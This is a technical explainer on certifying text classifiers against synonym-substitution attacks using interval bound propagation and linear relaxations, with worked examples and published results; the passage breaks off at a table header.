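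new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content.

The gates are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. All four quantities depend on words an attacker may replace, so each has an interval. If the old memory lies in [−1, 1] and the forget gate in [0.2, 0.8], their product lies in [−0.8, 0.8]. The new memory's interval then feeds into the next step, so any looseness in the intervals can build up over hundreds of words.

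The attention model is a version of Decomposable Attention, a network that classifies how two sentences are related. For each word in one sentence, it computes a score against every word in the other, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the other sentence's word vectors.

In the code that Jia and colleagues released, this attention uses a small feedforward network to reduce each word to one number, and the score for a pair of words is the product of their two numbers. The attacker may change only one of the sentences, so one factor in every score is known exactly, and multiplying by it does not loosen the bounds. In a Transformer's self-attention, each score is a dot product of two long vectors, both of which may vary. The model's results are therefore little evidence of how well IBP would work on a Transformer.

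### The training objective and the growing box

Jia and colleagues train on the same mixture of ordinary loss and worst-case bound as Huang and colleagues, but κ in Jia's formula stands for λ rather than 1 − λ. The final λ is 0.8 for all the IMDB models and 0.5 for all the models trained on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described below.

At the start of training, the bounds over the full box are very loose, so Jia and colleagues follow Gowal and colleagues in starting small. They shrink each box towards the original word by a factor ε, replacing the limits with

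φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − lᵢⱼ) and φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε(uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ).

At ε = 0, the box is a single point and the bound equals the ordinary loss. At ε = 1, the box is full size. In between, the box may contain no substitutes, so it serves only as an intermediate step in training. ε rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 20 to 50 epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the model, and λ rises from 0 to its final value over the same period. Training then continues with both at their final values. The CNN, for example, trains for 40 epochs with a growing box and 20 with the full one.

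Jia and colleagues tested both parts of this schedule on 1,000 reviews from the IMDB development set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the CNN, the LSTM and a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors.

| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and λ both rise | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| ε fixed at 1, λ rises | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| ε rises, λ fixed | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
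| ε and λ both fixed | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Jia et al. conclude that growing the box slowly is important. The second row supports this, with losses of 22, 5 and 19 points. But in the last row, with the full box and the full weight from the start, the LSTM loses only half a point and the bag-of-words model 2.5 points. For these two models, the full box seems to do harm mainly when combined with a rising λ. While λ is still small, the network may settle on weights that give very wide intervals and then be unable to leave them easily. The CNN does need the growing box, since its two worst results are the ones without it.

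Raising λ gradually didn't help any of the three models. Fixing it gave slightly better results, although a difference of a point or two on 1,000 reviews could be chance. Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite, and the main results use the schedule in which both rise.

### Results on IMDB and SNLI

All three IMDB models are small. The CNN and the LSTM differ from the bag-of-words model only in that they process the word vectors before averaging them. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the hypothesis. The two SNLI models are a bag-of-words model and the attention model.

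Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four random versions of each training example. They left out adversarial training because searching for an attack at every training step would have taken too long. To measure attack accuracy, they ran the genetic attack for 40 rounds, twice as many as Alzantot and colleagues did. They tested on all 9,824 SNLI test examples but only 1,000 random IMDB test reviews, because the attack is slow on long texts. Each cell of the table gives certified accuracy and then attack accuracy, both in per cent. Robust accuracy lies between them.

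| Model | Normal training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 – 9.6 | 3.5 – 34.6 | 68.9 – 70.5 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.1 – 7.9 | 0.3 – 35.2 | 74.2 – 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 – 6.9 | 0.0 – 33.0 | 63.0 – 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 – 40.5 | 7.7 – 68.5 | 72.7 – 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4 – 40.3 | 1.4 – 70.8 | 72.4 – 73.7 |

In every row, the certified accuracy of the IBP-trained model is higher than the attack accuracy of the other two models. A stronger attack could only lower the other models' figures, so the IBP-trained model is more robust on these test examples no matter how weak the genetic attack is. The paper's abstract in the ACL Anthology gives attack accuracies on IMDB of 12% for normal training and 41% for data augmentation, which don't match the results in the paper itself.

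IBP training's advantage over data augmentation is far larger on IMDB than on SNLI. SNLI hypotheses are short, so a few random versions cover much more of the possible substitutions than they do for a long review. According to the code's instructions, the augmented CNN classifies about 84% of development reviews correctly after random substitutions, almost the same as the 85% on unaltered reviews. Under the genetic attack, its accuracy on test reviews is 35.2%. Even with 64 random versions per review instead of four, data augmentation was much less robust than IBP training.

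The errors that remain after IBP training differ in the model's initial confidence and in how many words the attack changes. In 92% of the cases where the attack fooled the normally trained CNN, the model had put more than 70% probability on the correct class before the attack. The figure was 87% for the augmented CNN but only 14% for the IBP-trained CNN, so most of the IBP-trained model's failures were on reviews it was already unsure about. Some attacks on the normally trained CNN needed only a couple of changes, as when "found" became "discovered" in a review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than". Others needed many, including one with 15. Against the IBP-trained CNN, the attack almost always succeeded with a couple of changes or not at all, so accumulating many small shifts in the same direction, which makes the attack so effective on long reviews, had nearly stopped working.

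### The cost in accuracy and time

IBP training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words model's clean accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%. The CNN's drop accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the normally trained CNN's clean accuracy and the IBP-trained CNN's certified accuracy of 74.2%. The rest comes from reviews that the IBP-trained CNN classifies correctly but without a certificate.

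The IBP-trained CNN classifies only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than the normally trained CNN achieves on the test set, so overfitting doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may act as noise, but point out that a large enough network should still be able to fit the training set. They also consider that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help, and later work on training investigated this.

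An epoch of IBP training takes two to four times as long as an epoch of normal training. For the IBP-trained CNN, computing certificates for 1,000 test reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Can an LSTM remember and still have tight bounds?

The LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy of the three IBP-trained IMDB models, at 63.0%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the bounds get looser over its long chain of steps. However, its attack accuracy is only 1.7 points higher than its certified accuracy, so loose bounds on the trained model can't explain most of the shortfall. The long chain probably makes training harder, and keeping the intervals narrow during training lowers the model's accuracy.

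An LSTM could keep its interval bounds narrow by forgetting early words quickly. To test whether IBP training rules out long-term memory, Jia and colleagues set up an artificial task. The input is a sequence of three to ten words, and the answer is 1 if the first and last words are the same and 0 otherwise. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM can solve this task only by retaining the first word until the end. After training on 4,000 random sequences, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

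This shows that memory and tight intervals are compatible, but the task is easier than it looks because the words that can change are the ones that don't matter. An input gate close to zero blocks them, since multiplying even a wide interval by a number close to zero gives a narrow one. In a film review, the words that can change also carry the sentiment, so the network can't block them. The sequences are also much shorter than reviews. Even on this task, the model got stuck in poor solutions without 50 epochs of normal training before the box began to grow.

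### Words without substitutes

The substitution sets cover only the 50,000 words that have counter-fitted embeddings. Any other word has no substitutes, so an attacker can't change it. Training for certificates therefore strongly favors models that base their predictions on these unchangeable words. This would legitimately raise certified accuracy but, as Jia and colleagues note, would not make a model robust in any general sense. They prevent it on IMDB by deleting all words outside the vocabulary before the review is passed to the model.

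The deletion removes only part of the incentive. The 24,389 words without neighbours stay in the text because they are in the vocabulary, and they make up almost half of it. Many are probably rare, and a rare word can't affect the predictions for many reviews. But a network can still raise its certified accuracy by relying more on words that have no listed synonym, and the published results don't show how much the trained models do this.

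### How tight are the bounds?

For the IBP-trained CNN, certified and attack accuracy differ by 0.8 points, or eight of the 1,000 reviews. For every other review, the model is either certified robust or known to misclassify the review or a perturbed version of it. Tighter bounds could therefore certify at most eight more reviews on this model.

The close match is in the decisions, though, not in the widths of the intervals. Suppose the logit for a positive review really ranges from 3 to 4 and IBP returns [0.1, 9]. This interval is about nine times as wide as the true range, but it lies above zero, so IBP still certifies the review. Loose bounds can be good enough for certification if the network leaves a wide enough margin.

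The match also does not carry over to other networks. The augmented CNN has the same architecture, and its certificates use the same interval rules and substitution sets, but its certified accuracy is 0.3% and its attack accuracy is 35.2%. Errors that the attack missed may explain some of that gap, but Jia and colleagues warn that the bounds may be loose on models trained without IBP. They therefore used attack accuracy to compare training methods when they varied λ and the number of added examples.

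The tightness therefore comes from the learned weights. Training minimises the IBP bound directly, and Jia and colleagues keep the saved version of the model with the highest certified accuracy on the development set. Both steps favour networks whose interval bounds are tight.

Training can do this for shallow models like these, but it is less clear how well it works for deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable certified accuracy for IBP on BERT, a large pretrained Transformer, and attributes this to the intervals growing exponentially with the number of layers.

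## Intervals and linear bounds compared on a small network

IBP's intervals become too wide because IBP replaces the separate words at the input with a box, and because the intervals between layers don't record how neurons depend on one another. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, which avoids the widening at the input and reduces it between layers.

### The loss at the input

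Suppose three synonyms have embeddings (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the score is x₁ − x₂. The score is 0 for all three, but a box around them gives bounds of [−2, 2]. Jia and colleagues avoid this looseness by applying their linear layer to each word before drawing the box, but this works only until the network combines several words. A linear bound avoids it at any depth because we can evaluate the bound on the actual words.

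In this example, the linear lower and upper bounds both equal the score, and evaluating it at the three words gives exactly 0. This step, called concretization, turns a linear bound into a number by taking its minimum or maximum over the allowed inputs.

Concretization stays easy for a whole text because a linear function of the text is a constant plus one contribution from each word. If every word may change, the function's minimum over all versions of the text is the constant plus the smallest contribution at each position. For a review in which 40 words have six permitted forms each, finding this minimum takes 240 evaluations, although the review has 6⁴⁰ versions. The minimum is exact over real texts and doesn't rely on a box, so any remaining looseness comes from the difference between the linear function and the network.

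Because the contributions add up, a linear bound can also cover many changes made together. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use this to find parts of an input that can't affect a prediction. They add up the worst contribution of each part in a group and check whether the total could overturn the prediction. Testing each part on its own would be unsound, because changing two parts of an input, or two words in a text, may overturn the prediction even if changing either one alone doesn't.

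### The loss between layers

Now take a single input x in [−1, 1] and the function

ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

Both ReLU inputs are nonnegative for every allowed x, so the function always equals (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. IBP bounds the first term by [1, 3] and the second by [0, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives [−1, 3]. The upper bound of 3 comes from taking x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the second.

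The input box is exact here, so all of the looseness comes from treating the terms as independent, as in Albarghouthi's sum of x and −x. If we write each term as a function of x instead, the x cancels and the answer is exactly 1.

The linear bounds are exact here because both ReLUs are linear over the inputs they receive. When a ReLU's input range contains both negative and positive values, no single linear function describes it, so we need one line below it and another above it.

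### Lines around a ReLU

Let z be the number that enters a ReLU, and suppose we already know that z lies in [l, u]. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and its output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and its output is exactly z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and its output satisfies αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line for an undecided neuron is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). It lies above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex, and any line beneath it would fall below the ReLU at l or u. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It never rises above the ReLU because it is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z.

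Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some choices give much tighter bounds. Take the same function as before, but let x range over [−2, 1]. The first ReLU is still active, but the second is now undecided, with z = x + 1 in [−1, 2]. The true range of the function is [0, 1], and IBP gives [−2, 3]. The chord for the second ReLU is (2/3)(x + 2), so the function is at least (x + 2) − (2/3)(x + 2) = (x + 2)/3, whose minimum is 0. For the upper bound, we subtract the lower line instead, which gives (x + 2) − α(x + 1). With α = 1 this is 1, the exact maximum, but with α = 0 it is x + 2, which reaches 3.

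Early methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ made the lower line parallel to the chord. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which drops this restriction and chooses the lower slope α separately for each neuron. Its adaptive rule sets α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and the lower line, ((1 − α)u² + αl²)/2. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) developed a closely related method, DeepPoly, from abstract interpretation. According to *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, CROWN and DeepPoly give the tightest bounds among efficient methods that relax one neuron at a time.

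IBP also bounds every ReLU by two lines, but its lines are horizontal, at heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For an undecided neuron, these lines and the limits on z enclose a rectangle with twice the area of the triangle between the chord and the line with α = 0. For an active neuron, a linear relaxation has no error, but the horizontal lines still enclose a square. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that CROWN with horizontal lines everywhere gives exactly the IBP bounds.

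### Forward and backward propagation

There are two ways to combine the lines for single neurons into a bound for the whole network.

Forward propagation works from the input to the output and gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the input. To find a neuron's lower function, we multiply each weight by the lower function of the corresponding neuron in the previous layer if the weight is positive, or by its upper function if the weight is negative, and add the products. Concretizing the neuron's two functions gives the interval [l, u] that determines the lines for the next ReLU.

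Backward propagation starts at the output, which is an affine function of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, we replace each ReLU output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the ReLU inputs, which are affine functions of the previous layer. We substitute these functions, collect the terms for each neuron, and repeat until only the network's input remains.

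Backward propagation gives tighter bounds because it collects terms. If the output depends on one neuron along several paths, the paths' coefficients add up or cancel before we choose a line for that neuron. Forward propagation chooses the lines earlier, so it may use a neuron's upper line on one path and its lower line on another. Backward propagation needs an interval for every hidden neuron beforehand, since the lines depend on the interval's endpoints, l and u.

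### A network with two hidden layers

The appendix to *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* applies all three methods to a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and two hidden layers with two neurons each:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, with a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂);

v₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂, v₂ = 2a₁ + a₂, with c₁ = ReLU(v₁) and c₂ = ReLU(v₂).

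The output is y = −2c₁ + c₂.

**Intervals.** The affine rule puts z₁ in [−5, 7] and z₂ in [−10, 18]. After the ReLUs, a₁ lies in [0, 7] and a₂ in [0, 18]. The next layer gives v₁ in [−36, 28] and v₂ in [0, 32], so c₁ lies in [0, 28] and c₂ in [0, 32]. The output interval is therefore

[−2 · 28 + 0, −2 · 0 + 32] = [−56, 32].

**Forward linear bounds.** Both neurons in the first hidden layer are undecided. Their chords are

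a₁ ≤ (7/12)(z₁ + 5) and a₂ ≤ (9/14)(z₂ + 10),

and the example uses α = 0, so both lower lines are 0. Writing v₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ in terms of the inputs gives

v₂ ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26,

which is at most 24.29, compared with 32 from intervals. The interval calculation needs x₁ = 2 to bring z₁ up to 7 and x₁ = −2 to bring z₂ up to 18. In the linear bound, the coefficient of x₁ is 2.33 from the first neuron and −1.93 from the second, so the two nearly cancel.

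The bounds on v₁ stay at [−36, 28]. Its upper function depends only on the chord of a₁ and its lower function only on the chord of a₂, so nothing cancels.

In the second hidden layer, v₂ is never negative, so c₂ = v₂ exactly. The other neuron is undecided, with the chord c₁ ≤ 0.4375v₁ + 15.75. The upper bound on y uses c₁ ≥ 0 and is therefore 24.29. The lower bound combines the largest value of v₁ with the smallest value of v₂:

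−2(0.4375 · 28 + 15.75) + 0 = −56.

This is no better than IBP, because the calculation maximizes v₁ by putting a₁ on its chord, where it reaches 7, but minimizes v₂ by setting the same a₁ to 0.

**Backward linear bounds.** For the lower bound we again replace c₁ with its chord and c₂ with v₂:

y ≥ −0.875v₁ + v₂ − 31.5.

Now we substitute v₁ and v₂ before choosing any lines for the first hidden layer. The neuron a₁ appears with coefficient −3.5 through v₁ and 2 through v₂. Collecting the terms gives

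y ≥ −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.

Each neuron now has a single coefficient. We replace a₁ with its chord because its coefficient is negative, and a₂ with 0 because its coefficient is positive:

y ≥ −0.875z₁ − 35.875 = −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The minimum of this function is at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −42. The upper bound is the same as in the forward calculation. (The appendix prints it as 24.29 in one place and 24.28 in the other, but both are 170/7.)

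### The exact range

The published example ends with these three results. The exact range, and the variations on this network further down, are calculated here.

Since v₂ is never negative, the output is y = v₂ − 2 · ReLU(v₁). This has two cases:

y = 2a₁ + a₂ if a₂ ≥ 2a₁, and y = −6a₁ + 5a₂ if a₂ < 2a₁.

The output y is smallest when a₁ is large and a₂ is small. At x₁ = 2, a₂ stays at zero until x₂ reaches 1.5, where a₁ = 5.5 and y = −33. Moving x₂ either way from 1.5 raises y, because a smaller x₂ lowers a₁ and a larger x₂ raises a₂ four times as fast as a₁. Reducing x₁ doesn't lower y either, so −33 is the exact minimum.

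Wherever y is positive, it increases with x₂, so the maximum is at x₂ = 3. Along that edge, y is highest where the two cases meet, at x₁ = 6/7. There a₁ = 33/7, a₂ = 66/7 and y = 132/7, or about 18.86. The only other candidate, the corner x₁ = −2, gives y = 18.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 | 88 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.29 | 80.29 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.29 | 66.29 |
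| Exact range | −33 | 18.86 | 51.86 |

The IBP interval is 1.7 times as wide as the true range, and the backward one is about 1.3 times as wide. Whether the tighter bound affects certification depends on the margin. Suppose the last layer also added a constant of 45 and a positive output meant the correct class. The output would then always be at least 12. The backward method would give a lower bound of 3 and certify the prediction, while IBP and forward propagation would both give −11 and fail to certify it. With a constant of 60, all three methods would certify the prediction, so the backward method's extra computation would be unnecessary.

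### What each method costs

Let r be the amount of computation needed to run the network once. IBP computes two numbers per neuron, so it needs a small multiple of r. Forward propagation stores a coefficient for every input number that may change, which multiplies the computation by the number of such inputs, Dₓ. In a text with 200 replaceable words and 300 numbers per embedding, Dₓ is 60,000.

Backward propagation needs coefficients only for the outputs it bounds, and a classifier has few outputs. Most of the computation goes into finding the intervals for the hidden neurons. Fully backward propagation, as in the original CROWN, runs a separate backward calculation for each of the N neurons that need bounds.

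A hybrid avoids most of this work by taking the hidden intervals from IBP and using backward propagation only for the output. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this method as CROWN-IBP. In the small network, the hybrid gives the same result as the full backward calculation, [−42, 24.29]. IBP's interval for v₂ is [0, 32] instead of [0, 24.29], but the neuron is active either way and needs no relaxation. In larger networks, wide hidden intervals cause active or inactive neurons to be classified as undecided and move the chords upwards, so the hybrid usually loses some precision.

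Lyu and colleagues timed these methods on a normally trained classifier for handwritten digits, using one graphics processor. Their forward method is closely related to the one described above. In the table, D_y is the number of outputs.

| Hidden layers | Output | Cost in theory | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | r | 0.006 |
| IBP | backward | D_y · r | 0.011 |
| forward | forward | Dₓ · r | 0.027 |
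| forward | backward | (Dₓ + D_y) · r | 0.032 |
| backward | backward | N · r | 0.25 |

The measured times differ much less than the theoretical amounts of computation, presumably because a graphics processor computes many coefficients in parallel. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. On a small four-layer convolutional network for colour photographs, fully backward propagation needed more than 12 GB for a single image. A larger network also exceeded the graphics processor's memory, and on an ordinary processor the method took about half an hour per image.

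### When linear bounds are looser than intervals

Whether linear bounds are tighter than IBP depends on the lower slope. With α = 0, the lower line for an undecided neuron is the same as IBP's, and the chord is never above IBP's horizontal line. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu et al., 2019) proves that, with these lines, none of the linear methods in the table can give a looser output bound than IBP, because tighter lines shrink the set of values over which CROWN minimises, so the minimum stays the same or rises. It also proves that fully backward propagation is at least as tight as the other methods. The proof covers affine layers and increasing activation functions, but the products and softmax in attention need their own relaxations.

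CROWN's adaptive slopes have no such guarantee, and on the small network they give a looser lower bound on y than IBP does. Both neurons in the first hidden layer have u > |l|, so the adaptive rule sets both lower slopes to 1. This allows a₁ and a₂ to be negative in the calculation, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The lower bound on v₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ becomes 2z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + 6x₂, which can be as low as −8, so an active neuron is now treated as undecided. The interval for v₁ grows from [−36, 28] to [−40, 38.67]. Backward propagation then gives a lower bound of −78 on y, compared with −56 from IBP.

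This also happens in real networks. Lyu and colleagues applied the methods to an image classifier trained with IBP, and the table shows its certified accuracy in per cent.

| Lower slope | IBP | IBP, then backward | Forward | Forward, then backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adaptive | 29.90 | 14.34 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| α = 0 | 29.90 | 29.99 | 29.95 | 30.02 |

With adaptive slopes, forward propagation gave an average lower bound of about −246,000 on the correct class's lead over the other classes, while IBP gave 2.1. Setting α = 0 removed the problem, but the best linear method then certified only 0.12 points more than IBP.

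Lyu and colleagues attribute this small gain to inactive neurons. IBP training had left most of the network's neurons inactive for all allowed inputs. Both methods bound such a neuron's output at exactly 0, so linear bounds cannot improve on IBP for these neurons. In a normally trained network, they found that more than 95% of neurons were undecided. Linear bounds for that network were tighter than IBP bounds by several orders of magnitude, and adaptive slopes usually did better than α = 0.

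A user can combine two sound intervals for the same neuron by keeping the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit. Combining IBP's intervals with those from an adaptive method therefore guarantees a result no looser than IBP's. This adds little computation, but it can't recover the precision that a better slope would have given.

A lower slope between 0 and 1 can give a tighter bound than either 0 or 1. In the backward calculation for the small network, once we have the hidden intervals, only the lower slope of a₂ affects the final lower bound. Raising it from 0 to about 0.08 improves the bound from −42 to −40.69, and raising it further makes the bound worse. A real network has thousands of such slopes. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) describes α-CROWN, which adjusts them all together by gradient descent.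 The search can stop at any time, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

The same asymmetry helps when one program checks another's bounds. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, lets an outside verifier supply a certificate that Lean checks. The certificate's bound may be looser than the one Lean recomputes, but it may be tighter only if Lean can prove it.

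### The gap that better slopes cannot close

Better slopes can tighten the small network's output bound further if we also use them to compute the hidden intervals. A lower slope of 7/24 for a₂ reduces the upper bound on v₁ from 28 to 24.5, which lowers the chord for c₁. Choosing the best slope again for the output then gives a lower bound of −36.75. No choice of slopes improves on this, although the true minimum is −33.

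The remaining error comes from a single neuron. The relaxation reaches its bound of −36.75 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5, which is also where the true minimum lies. At this point z₁ = 5.5, so a₁ = 5.5 and y = −6 · 5.5 = −33. But the chord for a₁ is at 6.125, and the relaxation allows any value between the ReLU and the chord, so its minimum is −6 · 6.125 = −36.75. We can't lower the chord, because it touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval, and z₁ can reach both ends.

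*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this limit applies to all methods that relax each neuron separately. The smallest convex region around the graph of one undecided ReLU is the triangle formed by the chord, the horizontal axis and the line through the origin with slope 1. At best, such a method uses all these triangles exactly, which leads to a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints). CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and IBP all relax each neuron separately, so none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

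Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by solving the linear programs for every hidden neuron in several image classifiers. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a fast linear method by Wong and Kolter and an exact solver, which they limited to an hour per problem. The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, after two kinds of training on handwritten digits. The second kind used Wong and Kolter's bounds in the loss, and the network trained that way was tested against pixel changes up to five times as large as in the first test.

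| Training | Fast linear method | Best single-neuron relaxation | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.9 | 73.6 | at least 86.5 |
| With linear bounds | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.5 |

On the normally trained network, the best possible relaxation of this kind certified 8.7 points more than the fast method but at least 12.9 points less than the exact solver. On the other network, all three results were close. The experiments used small image classifiers, so these gaps may differ in size on text, but the limit doesn't depend on what the inputs represent.

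A method can get past it only by no longer treating each neuron separately over its whole interval. Salman and colleagues mention relaxing several neurons together, which keeps some of the dependence between them, and splitting undecided neurons into cases. In the small network, one split, on the sign of z₁, is enough to find the true minimum of y. If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0, and y can't be negative. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁, the upper bound on v₁ falls to 22, and the lower bound on y is −33, which is the true minimum. But each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 undecided neurons could need up to 2¹⁰⁰.

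## auto_LiRPA: both kinds of bound on the same text classifiers

The small network in the last section comes from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, a paper by Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues that is mainly about larger models. The paper also compares IBP with linear bounds on two sentiment classifiers under word substitution. On a Transformer trained normally, linear bounds certify up to 65% of the test sentences and IBP certifies 0.6%. On models trained for certification, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point.

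Earlier linear methods needed a new derivation by hand for each type of network. Xu and colleagues' program, auto_LiRPA, breaks a model written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, into elementary operations and applies a bounding rule to each one, much as PyTorch computes derivatives. In backward propagation, the program reaches an operation only after it has processed every operation that uses that operation's output, so the coefficients from all paths are complete. This order matters in a Transformer, where each word's vector feeds several parts of the attention calculation and also bypasses it.

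### Evaluating a linear bound under a budget

Suppose backward propagation has produced a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead, made up of a constant b plus one contribution from each word. If any number of words can be replaced, we minimize the bound by taking the smallest contribution at each position. If at most δ words can be replaced, we also have to choose which ones.

Xu and colleagues do this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one word at a time. Write cᵢ for the contribution of the original word at position i, and mᵢ for the smallest contribution among its alternatives. Let g(i, j) be the smallest possible value of b plus the first i contributions when exactly j of those i words are replacements. Word i either stays or changes, so

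g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + cᵢ, g(i−1, j−1) + mᵢ ).

With no replacements, g(i, 0) = b + c₁ + … + cᵢ. Entries with more replacements than words are impossible, so they count as infinite. For a text of n words, the lower bound is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). Upper bounds work the same way, with maxima in place of minima.

Take the text "really great film", a constant of 0.4 and these invented contributions:

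| Original word | Contribution | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.3 | truly 0.2, quite −0.4 |
| great | 1.0 | good 0.6, big −0.1 |
| film | 0.2 | movie −0.1 |

For δ = 1 we need two numbers after each word, one for no replacement and one for a single replacement:

- After "really", g(1, 0) = 0.7 and g(1, 1) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.
- After "great", g(2, 0) = 1.7 and g(2, 1) = min(0 + 1.0, 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.6.
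- After "film", g(3, 0) = 1.9 and g(3, 1) = min(0.6 + 0.2, 1.7 − 0.1) = 0.8.

The lower bound is 0.8, which comes from replacing "great" with "big". It is positive, so no single substitution can change the prediction. The bound still certifies the prediction for δ = 2, where it is 0.1, but not for δ = 3, where it is −0.2.

Sorting gives the same result. The worst replacements lower the total by 0.7, 1.1 and 0.3, so we can start from 1.9 and subtract the δ largest of these amounts. Each further replacement therefore lowers a given linear bound by no more than the previous replacement did.

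The dynamic programme needs little computation even when there are very many possible texts. A 32-word sentence with eight alternatives for each word has about 244 billion versions with up to six changes, but the programme evaluates only 288 words and fills in a table of about 200 entries. It finds the exact minimum of the linear function, though that function may be well below the network's true output.

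### Why the intervals ignore the budget

Interval propagation has no comparable step where the budget could be applied. Even with δ = 1, any of the three words in the example might be the one that changes, so each word's interval has to cover all its alternatives. The contributions then lie in [−0.4, 0.3], [−0.1, 1.0] and [−0.1, 0.2]. Adding their lower limits to the constant gives −0.2 for every budget, because the intervals don't include the limit on how many words can change.

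Huang and colleagues' stretched simplex does not help with a Transformer or an LSTM, so Xu and colleagues use Jia and colleagues' box. The resulting IBP certificates cover any number of substitutions, so a model's certified accuracy under IBP is the same for every substitution budget δ.

How much a linear method gains from the budget depends on how it computes the hidden intervals. Forward propagation gives every hidden neuron linear bounds in terms of the input, which the dynamic programme can evaluate under the budget. A small budget δ then gives narrower hidden intervals and tighter lines throughout the network. IBP+Backward, the paper's hybrid method, takes its hidden intervals from IBP, so it can use the budget only for the final linear function.

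### The two classifiers

Xu and colleagues use the two-class version of SST, a collection of film-review sentences that Huang and colleagues also used to test their word model. Huang's synonym list did not appear to be publicly available, so they use Jia and colleagues' substitution sets, including the language-model filter. The results are not directly comparable with either earlier study because the synonyms differ from Huang's, and the texts and budget differ from Jia's.

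One classifier is a one-layer Transformer with four attention heads (parallel attention calculations) and 64 hidden units. The other is a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions and also has 64 hidden units. The vocabulary contains every word that occurs at least twice in the training data, and both models cut off their input after 32 tokens.

Xu and colleagues simplify the Transformer's layer normalisation to make the model easier to certify. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in each word's vector and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. The simplified version omits this division, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) had done, and Xu and colleagues report that clean accuracy stays comparable. The certificates hold for this simplified model, not for a Transformer with standard layer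 normalisation.

Certified training takes 25 epochs. During the first ten, Xu and colleagues gradually move each substitute's embedding from the original word's embedding to its own position. For IBP, this produces the same growing box that Jia and colleagues used. It also works for linear bounds, which need the individual words. The training data include every labelled phrase within a sentence for the first 20 epochs and only full sentences after that.

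Ordinary training is much shorter. The commands in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* specify two epochs for the Transformer and ten for the LSTM.

### Results after ordinary training

The table shows the certified accuracy (%) of the ordinarily trained models. "Forward + backward" means forward propagation computes the hidden intervals and backward propagation bounds the output.

| Model | Bounds | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 | δ = 6 | Clean |
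|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
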